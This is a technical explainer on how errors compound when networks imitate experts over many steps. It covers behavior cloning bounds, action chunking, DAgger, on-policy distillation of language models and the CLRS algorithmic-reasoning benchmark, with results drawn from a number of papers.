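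Errors shrink in system 1 only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system 2 only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of a shrinks errors in both systems. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies the size of an error by 1.1875 per step in both systems (with alternating signs in system 2), so an error of one millionth in x grows to about 29 after 100 steps.

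Doing nothing is safe in system 1 because, although x on its own would grow by half at every step, it pushes y in the opposite direction, and y pulls x back. Copying the expert is unsafe because the copied action −0.75y cancels that pull. The expert could safely cancel it because the expert also corrected x directly, which the demonstrations don't show. In the recursion, ε is tiny and the expert's L is 0, but the copy's L is above 1.

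The full proof also needs a source of initial error, because with enough data a learner could recover a purely linear expert's actions in the recorded states exactly. So Simchowitz and colleagues added a separate region where the expert follows a complicated curve that a learner can recover from n demonstrations only up to an error of order ε_n. Runs that start there arrive near zero with a small error in x.

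The resulting theorem concerns policies that respond smoothly to the current state and whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on that state. For some family of stable problems, a learner can keep its error on the expert's states to order ε_n. But every method that returns such a policy has, on at least one problem in the family, an error in use of at least order

min{1.05^H × ε_n, a cap}.

The cap depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The theorem restricts only the form of the policy, so neither a different training loss nor reinforcement learning from the same recordings helps.

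If the system is unstable without the expert, the factor rises to 2^H and the result applies to every kind of policy, including those with memory, provided the state has enough dimensions. However, both theorems assume that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions. A learner that knew this could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

More varied demonstrations also help. In the two-system example, a single demonstration with x different from 0 would be enough to identify the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the expert keeps the system stable and the expert's states spread out enough in every direction, the error of ordinary behavior cloning grows at most in proportion to H, rather than exponentially.

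They also trained networks on a system built like the one in the proof. As training went on, behavior cloning's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. Over long runs, random actions did better than any learned policy that chose one action at a time, because the system damped the random disturbances. Policies that committed to several actions at once avoided the exponential growth in error.

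### Action chunking

Robotics networks commonly commit to several actions at once, a practice called action chunking. The network observes the state, predicts a sequence of actions and carries out some or all of them before observing the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why this can stop errors from growing.

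In the two-system example, the damage comes from the learner's repeated reactions to x. A chunking policy doesn't react between observations, and during that time a system that is stable by itself reduces the error. Suppose a mistaken reaction can multiply an error by 5, after which the system shrinks it by 10 percent per step. Over a chunk of ℓ steps, the overall factor is 5 × 0.9^ℓ, which falls below 1 at 16 steps, so chunks at least that long make the error shrink instead of grow.

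Zhang and colleagues proved a general version. If the system is stable without feedback and the chunks exceed a certain length, the squared error of the whole run is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, and the constant doesn't depend on the run's length. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the system and the policy. The proof assumes that the learned policy would be stable in some hypothetical version of the system, which needn't resemble the real one, but ordinary training doesn't enforce this assumption.

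Their experiments fit the theory. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, they trained networks on 100 demonstrations from an expert that was itself a network and always chose the same action in the same state. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, but predicting long chunks and executing only the first action did not. The robot arm has a low-level controller that steers it toward each commanded position, which makes the system stable between observations. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking severely hurt performance there.

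For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations, but recording the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, and the recording shows how the expert brings it back. They train on a mix of these runs and undisturbed ones, because disturbed runs alone leave a lasting error. With the mix, the bound on squared error grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially. On HalfCheetah, the method did about as well as DAgger, which needs repeated access to the expert.

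It is less clear whether robots benefit from chunking for this reason. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) favor another explanation, based on the demonstrator's memory. A person may pause before gripping an object and know how long the pause has lasted. A typical robot policy sees only the last one or two camera images, which look the same throughout the pause, so it may never grip the object. Carrying out a long chunk takes the policy past the pause.

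To test this, they trained policies that always predicted 15 actions and varied how many the robot carried out before looking again. In four simulated tasks, policies trained on human demonstrations did best with an intermediate number. When the training data came instead from automated demonstrators whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, carrying out one action at a time was best in every task. They then added pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to the automated demonstrator in one task, assembling furniture, and an intermediate number was best again.

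On the furniture task, they also tried two ways of reducing compounding error: using more demonstrations, and adding corrections by the demonstrator at points where the policy's own runs had gone wrong. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless demonstrator, carrying out four actions at a time was best, as expected from the stability explanation. With 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the advantage of long chunks had mostly gone. Three rounds of 40 corrections slightly favored shorter chunks with the memoryless demonstrator and made no noticeable difference with the other demonstrator.

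Giving the policy a longer memory had a larger effect. Policies trained on 200 human demonstrations did best carrying out one or two actions at a time when they saw 16 to 20 past images instead of two. With 1,000 demonstrations from the automated demonstrator that had pauses and hidden plans, policies with long memories and chunks of fewer than four actions succeeded in up to 93.2 percent of runs. The best policy with a short memory used chunks of six actions and succeeded in 90.6 percent. Longer memory also favored shorter chunks in two tasks on real robots, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag.

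These findings are consistent with the theorem, which says that chunking can prevent exponential growth when the system is stable and the data don't determine the right reaction. They suggest that a few hundred varied demonstrations often determine it well enough. The tool-hanging result is harder to explain, because its demonstrator had no memory and the network saw the full state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that 100 demonstrations were too few. Another possibility is that keeping only the demonstrator's successful attempts, about 70 percent of the total, may have made its actions appear to depend on the past. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet, and the comparison of remedies for compounding error covers only one task.

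### Extra loops inside a network

A stable update can also fail by losing information about the problem. Some networks apply the same layers repeatedly to an internal state, so that they can spend more computation on harder problems. Researchers often train them on small problems, such as short mazes, and then run more loops on larger ones. Too many loops can lead to overthinking, where the answer gets worse, sometimes after it was already right.

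Error buildup is hard to avoid if the network sees the problem only at the start, because the state then has to store the problem as well as the partial solution. If the update shrinks all differences, it also shrinks the difference between one maze and another, and after enough loops every maze leads to the same answer. If it doesn't shrink them, errors can build up. For instance, repeatedly halving a number x brings it toward 0 whatever x was. But the update h ← 0.5h + 0.5x, which uses x again at every step, converges to x and still halves any error in h.

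*End-to-end Algorithmic Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2022) proposed a remedy of this kind called recall, in which the network receives the original problem again at every loop. The paper combined recall with progressive training, which runs the network for a random number of loops and then trains only how it continues from the state it has reached. The network therefore can't depend on the loop count and has to learn an update that still works when repeated. With both changes, the networks solved mazes and other puzzles much larger than those in training and kept their answers when run for additional loops. This resembles self-stabilization, but it is a tendency learned in training, without Dijkstra's guarantee for every starting state.

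Language models with looped layers now use similar methods. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such networks, describes Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that receives the input again at every loop and was trained with varying numbers of loops. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, Huginn scores 58.5 percent with 8 loops, 64.7 with 16 and 65.2 with 32. Scores would level off like this if the state were settling down, but they can also level off for other reasons.

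Le and colleagues warn that a model can run more loops in use without exceeding the number it was trained with. They also distinguish running more loops from solving longer problems. In one experiment they cite, a model trained with 8 loops on problems of up to 12 reasoning steps solved some longer problems when it ran more than 8 loops.

A flat average can also hide overthinking, if later loops spoil as many answers as they fix. One measure in the survey counts a problem as solved if the answer was right after any of the loops. The gap between this score and the score at the chosen stopping point shows how many correct answers the stopping rule misses. Le and colleagues list as future work counting how often further loops correct errors and how often they introduce new ones.

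### Neural emulators of physical equations

The same problem arises in networks that replace physics solvers, but the state contains many more numbers. It is a whole field, such as the motion of a fluid at every point on a grid, and the network predicts the field a moment later. In *HERO*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained such emulators on 50 recordings of 51 states each, then ran them for 200 steps, about four times the length of a recording.

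They compared three ways of training a Fourier neural operator, a network that processes a field partly through its spatial frequencies. The plain version learned single steps. The push-forward version also trained on its own outputs. HERO, their method, trained on its own outputs over five steps and also compared them with a bad run. To get the bad run, it generated candidates using an older copy of the network, a slightly disturbed input and the current network, then picked the one that went wrong most. The loss put more weight on cases where the current network hadn't clearly improved on the bad run.

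All three versions had similar errors early in the 200-step runs. The plain version's error then rose quickly. Push-forward training delayed the rise, but the error later grew in much the same way. HERO's error stayed lower and grew more slowly. The figures below cover the first 100 steps and give errors as multiples of the size of the correct field. The growth column shows the error at step 100 divided by the error at step 1. If each step added the same amount of error, the growth would be 100.

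| Equation | Plain: step 1 | Plain: step 100 | Growth | HERO: step 1 | HERO: step 100 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.043 | 0.54 | 13 | 0.017 | 0.15 | 9 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 0.019 | 1.13 | 60 | 0.015 | 0.64 | 43 |
| Anisotropic diffusion | 0.088 | 1.87 | 21 | 0.057 | 0.52 | 9 |
| Navier–Stokes | 0.045 | 13.6 | 304 | 0.033 | 4.1 | 126 |

The one-step error for Navier–Stokes, which here describes turbulence dying down in a fluid, is about the same as for Burgers, a simpler flow equation. After 100 steps, the Navier–Stokes error is 25 times as large as the Burgers error. If the recursion held exactly, 304-fold growth in the error would correspond to a stretch factor of about 1.02 per step, and HERO's 126-fold growth to about 1.005. These figures are rough because the error is measured relative to the size of the correct flow, which weakens over time, so the relative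 error would rise even if the absolute error stayed the same.

For Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, growth below 100 doesn't mean that errors fade. The equation is chaotic, so states that start close together separate even under its exact solution. Its fields also stay within a limited range, which limits how much two unrelated fields can differ. An emulator with even small errors can't follow such a system exactly for long, so a fair test of long runs must also check whether the emulator reproduces the system's typical behavior.

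HERO reduces the final error more than it extends the usable run. The average number of steps before the error passed 10 percent rose from 17.6 to 26.5 on Navier–Stokes and from 35.6 to 81.7 on Burgers. A further test used a fluid driven by a steady force, with a lower viscosity than in training. The error passed 10 percent within about three steps, and after 200 steps it was 1.21 times the size of the correct field with HERO, compared with 2.29 times for the plain version.

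## Training the network on the states it reaches by itself

When a copied policy fails in states that no demonstration covered, one remedy is to ask the expert what to do there. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), in 2011. Related methods are now used to train language models. According to recent theory, much of the classical advantage disappears when the demonstrations are clean and the learner can represent the expert. DAgger also works best when the expert can recover from mistakes, an ability that human drivers usually have and algorithms often lack.

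### DAgger

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Record some of the expert's runs and train a policy on them, as in behavior cloning.
2. Run the learned policy and save the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best on validation runs.

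Ross and colleagues tested this in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A human demonstrated with a joystick. The learner was a linear formula that computed a steering angle five times a second from an image of the game shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each of 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. Behavior cloning learned from the human's own laps. Adding more laps didn't reduce its falls, because most of the laps were alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. DAgger's kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

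The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, so that less data comes from states that only a poor policy would reach. In Super Mario Bros., where stages are about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, halving the expert's share of the actions each round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round.

### Recoverability

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much a single mistake costs if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Let Q(x, a) be the average total reward from taking action a in state x and then letting the expert finish the run. Foster and colleagues define the recoverability parameter as

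μ = the largest value of Q(x, expert's action) − Q(x, a),

over all states, actions and times. A small μ means that the expert can always limit the damage. On a wide road, a bad turn of the wheel costs a moment of driving off center. Next to a cliff, it may cost the rest of the trip.

Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert at an average share ε of steps, measured on the states the learner itself reaches. Imagine a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes only one decision, which costs at most μ if it is wrong. Moving it from the start of the run to the end takes H such changes, so the learner's total loss is at most

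μHε.

The bound for behavior cloning was εH², with ε measured on the expert's states. If each of the H steps can earn a reward of up to 1, μ can be as large as H, in which case the two formulas are the same.

DAgger still has to make ε small on states that change whenever the policy changes. Each new policy is trained on all the states seen so far, so the policies' average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy for all those states. At least one of the policies must then do about that well on the states it reaches itself. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped training loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. If no available policy fits all the states well, ε stays large.

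Foster and colleagues express the guarantee in terms of data. After n runs with expert labels, the loss is at most of order

μH × log|Π| / n,

where Π is again the set of available policies. The table uses ε = 0.001 for the loss and a policy that takes 1,000 bits to specify for the data, and it leaves out constants.

| Horizon | Limit on steps lost, μ = 1 | Limit on steps lost, μ = H | Runs needed to lose at most one step, μ = 1 | Runs needed, μ = H |
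|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 69,000 | 6.9 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 690,000 | 690 million |

A run ten times as long needs ten times as many labeled runs when μ = 1 and a hundred times as many when μ = H.

In the three-state example from Janson's slides, the learner never leaves the bad state. If the right action leads straight back to the good state, μ is 1, and DAgger would supply the missing label as soon as the learner visited the bad state. If no action leads out, μ is H − 1, and labels collected in the bad state are useless.

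### From steering to text

Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on handwritten words, which the learner read one letter at a time, using its previous guess as an input. Accuracy was 82 percent when the learner read each letter separately, 83.6 percent when it was trained with the correct previous letter as an input, and 85.5 percent with DAgger. The correct labels are easy to supply in this task because a wrong guess about one letter doesn't change what the next letter is.

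Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, gives a model practice with its own mistakes. During training, it replaces some of the correct earlier words with the model's own predictions, more often as training goes on. An earlier word can change what should follow, but the method keeps the original text as the target, so some of the targets are wrong for the text the model has written. If the text is "I had tea and then coffee" and the model predicts "coffee" as the third word, the targets still lead to "I had coffee and then coffee".

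Another option is to add errors to the demonstrations on purpose, like the noise that made the robot demonstrations in the previous section more varied. This takes less computation than running the learner, but the added errors may differ from those the learner makes. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a network that searches for documents in several steps, adding each passage it finds to its next query. On questions that needed four passages, 70 percent of the states at the third step and 89 percent at the fourth contained a wrong passage. Across all questions, the network found a missing passage in 67 percent of states without a wrong passage, but in only 28 percent of states with one.

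Some of that gap arises because mistakes are more common on hard questions. When Qiu and colleagues deleted the wrong passages from the contaminated states, success rose from 20.8 to 32.1 percent, which measures the harm done by the passages themselves. They then trained the network on a mixture of clean states and states it had reached by itself. Adding the same number of artificial wrong passages to clean states gave about half the benefit. Using the network's own states was little better than using artificial ones if they were collected only once. The rest of the gain came from collecting the network's states again in every training round, as the network and its mistakes changed.

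### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a smaller or weaker model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. The simplest method is behavior cloning on text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher scores each token by the probability that it would have written that token at that point.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, write out both objectives. With T for the teacher's next-token probabilities and S for the student's, they are

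teacher-forced: the sum over positions of KL(T ‖ S), with prefixes from a fixed text

on-policy: the sum over positions of KL(S ‖ T), with prefixes the student wrote.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), is the average of log(P/Q) over tokens drawn from P, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal. The on-policy version therefore changes both where the prefixes come from and the order of the two distributions in the divergence.

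The direction of the KL divergence matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives 49 percent each to two good tokens and 2 percent to a bad one. One student puts 98 percent on the first good token and 1 percent on each of the others. A second student gives every token a third. KL(T ‖ S) is 1.58 for the first student and 0.32 for the second, so it strongly favors the second, even though that student picks the bad token a third of the time. KL(S ‖ T) is 0.63 for the first and 0.68 for the second, which slightly favors the first. Roughly, the teacher-forced objective penalizes a student for leaving out things the teacher might write, while the on-policy objective does so for writing things the teacher wouldn't.

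Each token the student writes gets a training signal of log T − log S, where T and S are the probabilities the teacher and the student gave that token. If S is 0.5 and T is 0.01, the signal is −3.9, and training makes the token less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning may instead give one reward for a whole answer.

Chen and colleagues used this method to repair quantized models, which store each weight in fewer than three bits instead of the usual 16. Teacher-forced distillation restored performance much better on short answers than on long ones. Across six quantized models, it recovered 86 percent of the original score on multiple-choice questions that required no writing, 56 percent on school arithmetic problems with answers of about 130 tokens, and 16 percent on competition problems with answers averaging 3,200 tokens. The longer problems were also harder, so length can't explain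 the whole decline, but the failures looked like errors building up over a run. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 70 percent of one model's answers ended in repeated phrases.

On-policy training reduced that share to 17 percent, close to the original model's 12 percent. It also raised accuracy from 10.4 to 24.2 percent, compared with 27.2 percent for the original. The recovered share of the MATH-500 score, averaged over eight quantized models, rose from 35 to 70 percent. Continuing the teacher-forced training for the same number of steps helped much less. However, the on-policy stage also rewarded correct final answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the student's own text.

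*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using agents that fix software faults. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained to imitate a 30-billion-parameter teacher. In the paper's version of DAgger, either the teacher or the student is chosen at random to act at each turn, and the teacher is chosen less often as training proceeds. The teacher supplies the label at every turn, whoever acts. The figures are the shares of 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, that each student solved.

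| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Behavior cloning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

For the 4B student, DAgger's lead over behavior cloning is about 20 problems. Chance could explain part of that, but DAgger also did better with the larger student. Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's predictions were from the teacher's in states the student had reached. With behavior cloning, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

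An agent can also learn to recover from recorded runs, because teachers make mistakes too. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on the first 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of a teacher's command-line runs. The number of successful attempts in which the agent hit a problem and recovered rose from 61 with 4,000 tokens to 82 with 12,000, but only to 83 with 16,000. Successes without such a problem also became more common, so longer recordings seem to have improved the agent generally, not only its ability to recover.

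### When interaction with the expert helps

These results are in tension with the theory. If every step can earn a reward of 1, Foster and colleagues' log-loss bound for behavior cloning, which uses no interaction, matches DAgger's bound at μ = 1. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, interaction can't improve on this bound in the worst case.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested this with experts that the student could certainly represent. They made each expert by improving a language model with reinforcement learning, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the expert. On number puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, training on the expert's text was enough to match the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. The gains elsewhere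 must therefore come from conditions that the idealized theory leaves out. Three papers from June and July 2026 each study one of these conditions.

**Noisy experts.** Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert that acts correctly with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. The learner wants to match the expert without the noise. Even if it knows the noise distribution, the number of recorded runs it needs can grow as

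(1 − η)^−(H+2).

With 1 percent noise, this factor is about 2.8 at 100 steps, 155 at 500 and 23,600 at 1,000. With 0.1 percent noise, it is only 2.7 at 1,000 steps. The growth becomes serious once η exceeds about 1/H, the point at which a typical run contains an error.

If one error ruins the rest of a recording, only an error-free recording shows what to do near the end. At 1 percent noise, about one recording in 23,000 reaches step 1,000 without an error. An interactive learner avoids this problem because it can reach the late states itself and ask the expert what to do there. Each answer is wrong only with probability η. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of runs such a learner needs grows at most with the square of H. If the noise-free expert always picks the same action in the same state, the number need not grow with H.

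They tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with the intermediate results written out. The noisy expert corrupted each token with probability 0.2 until its first error and then wrote only random tokens. Behavior cloning learned nothing from this expert, even after more than a million queries, and standard on-policy distillation also learned nothing. A modified version of on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote its most likely token each time instead of sampling one, reached perfect accuracy. A student that samples will sometimes reproduce the expert's noise, and after an error this expert gave it only random tokens to learn from. With a clean expert, most methods worked and behavior cloning learned fastest.

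**Experts the student can't represent.** Zhang and colleagues show that interaction can help even in one-step tasks, where errors can't compound. Suppose a strong teacher nearly always solves a problem by a method beyond the student's capacity, but once in 1,000 answers uses a simpler method that the student could learn. Few recorded answers are then useful to the student, and in the worst case the number it needs grows in inverse proportion to how often the teacher uses the simpler method. A student that writes its own answers will try methods within its reach, and the teacher can score those.

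This only works if the teacher gives higher scores to the correct answers among those the student can produce. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with two different 7-billion-parameter teachers. The student's accuracy on competition problems rose from 25.0 to 32.8 percent with one teacher and to 27.1 percent with the other.

They also question whether the student needs to resemble the teacher at all. DeepSeek-R1 and an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its answers differed by at least 30 percent in the distribution of answer lengths alone, yet their accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points. This makes Rohatgi and colleagues' worry about distances between whole documents less serious, because a large distance may consist mostly of differences in wording that don't affect whether an answer is right.

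**Learning the values of actions.** If two actions are equally good in every state, an expert may choose between them by an arbitrary rule that is very hard to copy, even though the value of each action is simple to describe. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) designed a learner that only has to represent those values, the function Q defined above. At each step of the run, it asks the expert for actions in states the learner has reached, looks for a value function that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over its own, and becomes more likely to choose actions with high values under that function.

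Such a learner may choose differently from the expert and still do equally well, but it then reaches states the expert never visits, which is why it needs interaction. Viano and colleagues proved that a learner with only recordings may need a number of recordings proportional to the number of states, even in a two-step task with just two candidate value functions. The guarantee for their own method requires many expert queries in long runs, because the number of queries grows with the fifth power of H.

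In four simulated control tasks, learners with between 2 and 64 units per layer imitated an expert network with 64. Behavior cloning and DAgger both did well at 64 units and got worse as the learner shrank. The value-based learner kept performing well even with two units. Collecting the expert's actions in the states the learner reached was therefore not enough for a small learner that was still trained to copy every action.

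### What an algorithm should teach from a corrupted state

A classical algorithm is a convenient expert for DAgger because it can label states with little computation. But it was designed for the states that correct runs reach, so running it correctly from a corrupted state may still produce a wrong answer.

In the running-sum example, the total stood at 8 instead of 7 before the last number, 30. The algorithm's label for the next state is 38, which trains the network to add correctly but does not correct the total to 37. If only the final answer counts, and a correct one scores 1, the mistake loses the full point even when the exact algorithm finishes the run. So μ is 1, its maximum on this scale, and DAgger's limit is Hε, which for small ε is also the baseline's chance of failure. DAgger may still reduce ε by giving the network practice with unfamiliar states, but each remaining error does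 as much harm as before.

Scheduled sampling would use 37, the correct total, as the target, but a network given only 8 and 30 would then be learning that 8 + 30 = 37. Its input is the same whether the 8 is mistaken or correct, so this label contradicts those from correct runs. To learn a repair, the network needs input that reveals the error, in this case the figures already added. Even then, it would have to redo the whole sum in one step to output 37, which defeats the purpose of learning a simple step and repeating it. An expert that taught repair in manageable steps would have to go back and add the figures again.

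Sometimes the algorithm has no step that can correct the network's mistake. Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding the half that can't contain it. To find 5 in the list 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20, it compares 5 with the middle number, 11, and keeps 2, 5, 8. If a network imitating this procedure wrongly keeps 14, 17, 20, the correct rule compares 5 with 17, then with 14, and reports that 5 isn't in the list. Every label after the mistake follows the rule correctly, but the answer is still wrong. An expert that could correct the mistake would have to notice that 5 is smaller than every remaining number, still have access to the full list, and widen the range, which ordinary binary search never does.

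A repairing expert therefore needs a test of whether the current state can still lead to the right answer, and the data to rebuild the state if it can't. The learner needs access to the same data, a way to make the repair, and enough remaining steps to finish it. Some algorithms already meet these conditions for certain errors. Bellman–Ford, for example, can correct distances that are too high. Sorting by swapping neighbors undoes a wrong swap on a later pass, but if an error overwrites one number with another, further sorting can't recover the lost number.

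In Qiu and colleagues' document search, mistakes can be repaired. Each training question comes with the full set of passages that answer it, so the label in any state is the first passage still missing. Retrieving a wrong passage makes the next query worse but doesn't remove anything the search needs. They call this expert a dynamic oracle, a term from sentence parsing for an expert that can give the best next move even after a mistake. Its labels are based on the goal, whereas an update rule only specifies the next step.

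*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) notes that some methods for training agents likewise give the teacher privileged information, meaning facts about the task that the student won't have when it is used. This can make the teacher better at correcting errors. But as with the driver who remembers a hidden cyclist, if the right correction depends on something the student can't observe or work out, the student can't learn when to apply it.

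### When the teacher scores text it would never write

Language model teachers have a similar weakness. They predict likely text, and a likely continuation of a flawed derivation may preserve the flaw. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured this by having a 4-billion-parameter teacher finish answers begun by a 0.6-billion-parameter student. The teacher was much more accurate than the student when the student's part was short, but its accuracy dropped quickly toward the student's level as that part grew longer.

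The late part of an answer was also much less useful for training. Using the teacher's scores for only the first 30 percent of tokens worked at least as well as using all of them, while using only the last 30 percent taught the student almost nothing. The paper therefore proposes giving later tokens less weight the further the student has already diverged from the teacher. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a larger teacher, accuracy on a set of competition problems after ten training steps was 49.3 percent with this weighting and 42.4 percent without it. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to 49.7 versus 48.0 percent, so the weighting mostly made training faster.

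Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call the problem reversed exposure bias, because the teacher is now the model given unfamiliar text. They report that teachers gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did, so the scores mostly discouraged what the student wrote without indicating a better alternative. This is weak evidence by itself, because the average of log S − log T over tokens drawn from the student is KL(S ‖ T), which is never negative, however useful the teacher's scores are. Their stronger evidence is that the teacher's predictions after the student's text differed more and more from its predictions after its own text as the answers got longer.

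Their remedy adds corrections to the training text. The student writes step by step while the teacher checks how probable each step is. If a step's probability falls below a threshold, which is lower where the teacher is uncertain, the method looks back for the sharpest drop in probability and has the teacher continue from just before it. The student then trains on its own attempt, including the mistake, followed by a phrase that marks the change of direction and the teacher's correction. This improved reasoning scores by about 3 percent on average. However, the check can't distinguish wrong steps from unusual but correct ones, because the teacher gives both low probabilities.

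Li and colleagues reduce the problem in another way, by mixing teacher and student turns so that the teacher regularly steers the run back toward states where its advice is useful. The advantage over on-policy distillation, where the student completes every run alone, was largest early in training, when the student was weakest. After about 3,000 training examples, their 4B agent solved 20 percent of a 100-problem sample, compared with 13 percent for on-policy distillation.

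## Networks trained on the steps of classical algorithms

Imitating a classical algorithm avoids many of the complications of imitating a person or a language model, because a computer can produce any number of correct demonstrations, record every intermediate state and check every answer. Researchers who train networks to carry out such algorithms call their field neural algorithmic reasoning. Yet networks that do almost perfectly on small problems often fail on problems four times larger. Larger problems require longer runs, but that only partly explains the failures.

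### The CLRS benchmark

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced the field's standard test. It covers 30 algorithms for tasks that include sorting, searching, finding routes and matching text. The algorithms come from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, whose authors' initials give the benchmark its name. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) presents runs of the same algorithms as text for language models.

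Every problem becomes a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In sorting, each number in the list is a node. Each node points to the one before it in the current order, and the first node points to itself. The network can therefore rearrange the list by changing pointers, without writing out any numbers.

Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those before it. Starting from 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the list passes through these orders:

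2, 5, 4, 3, 1

2, 4, 5, 3, 1

2, 3, 4, 5, 1

1, 2, 3, 4, 5

The hints record each order as pointers, along with markers for the number being inserted and the place where it goes. A network carries out the algorithm as follows:

1. An encoder turns each node's value, position and current hints into a vector (a list of numbers).
2. A second network, the processor, passes messages between the nodes and updates their vectors.
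3. A decoder reads the next hints from the vectors. After the first insertion, 2 should point to itself, 5 to 2, and 4 to 5.
4. The predicted hints and the vectors go back in, along with the original input, and the same weights perform the next step.
5. After the last step, another decoder reads the answer, which here is the final set of pointers.

The state has two parts, the predicted hints and the vectors. Training compares the predicted hints with the correct ones, but there are no correct values for the vectors. The network doesn't have to learn when to stop, because the benchmark runs it for as many steps as the real algorithm takes.

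Veličković and colleagues trained their networks on problems with 16 nodes and tested them on problems with 64 (for string matching, 20 and 80). The table shows results for one of their five network designs, in which every node exchanges messages with every other. The score is roughly the share of correct individual predictions, such as pointers, so a list with one wrong pointer still gets most of the points.

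| Algorithm | Score at training size | Score at test size |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Bellman–Ford | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| Kruskal's algorithm | 99.7% | 71.0% |
| Insertion sort | 96.7% | 19.8% |
| Depth-first search | 100.0% | 6.5% |
| Bubble sort | 94.5% | 5.3% |
| Naive string matching | 100.0% | 3.9% |
| Average of all 30 | 96.6% | 51.0% |

Scores tended to hold up best for algorithms that take few steps. Breadth-first search explores a graph outward from a starting node, one layer at a time. The test graphs are so dense that the search finishes in about two steps, so its near-perfect score is little evidence of accuracy over long runs. Bubble sort repeatedly compares neighboring numbers, and a list four times as long needs about 16 times as many comparisons. But a larger problem also changes each step, since a node receives messages from 64 nodes instead of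 16. The drop in scores could therefore come from the extra steps, the change to each step, or both.

### Experiments with hints

During training, the original networks received the correct hints half the time and their own predicted hints otherwise. Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, removed this partial teacher forcing, so the networks trained only on their own predicted hints, as they do in use. Earlier attempts had failed because of numerical hints, such as path lengths. An error in one number fed into the next step, where it could cause a larger error, and the training loss grew without limit. Ibarz and colleagues made training stable by starting with smaller weights for these inputs and limiting how much one batch of examples could change the network.

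When they put teacher forcing back, scores fell considerably on the sorting algorithms and on Kruskal's algorithm, which connects all the nodes of a graph using the smallest total edge weight. Scores rose on naive string matching, which tries each position in a text in turn. When they trained one network on all 30 algorithms and removed their improvements one after another, restoring teacher forcing lowered scores the most.

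The network trains on states it reached itself, as in DAgger, but the targets still come from the correct run, as in scheduled sampling. The network also receives the original problem again at every step, unlike in the running-sum example, so it has the information it needs to return to the correct run.

More varied training problems and several changes to the network raised the average score at 64 nodes to 76.0 percent, from 52.3 percent for the best earlier design. Depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up, still scored only 47.8 percent.

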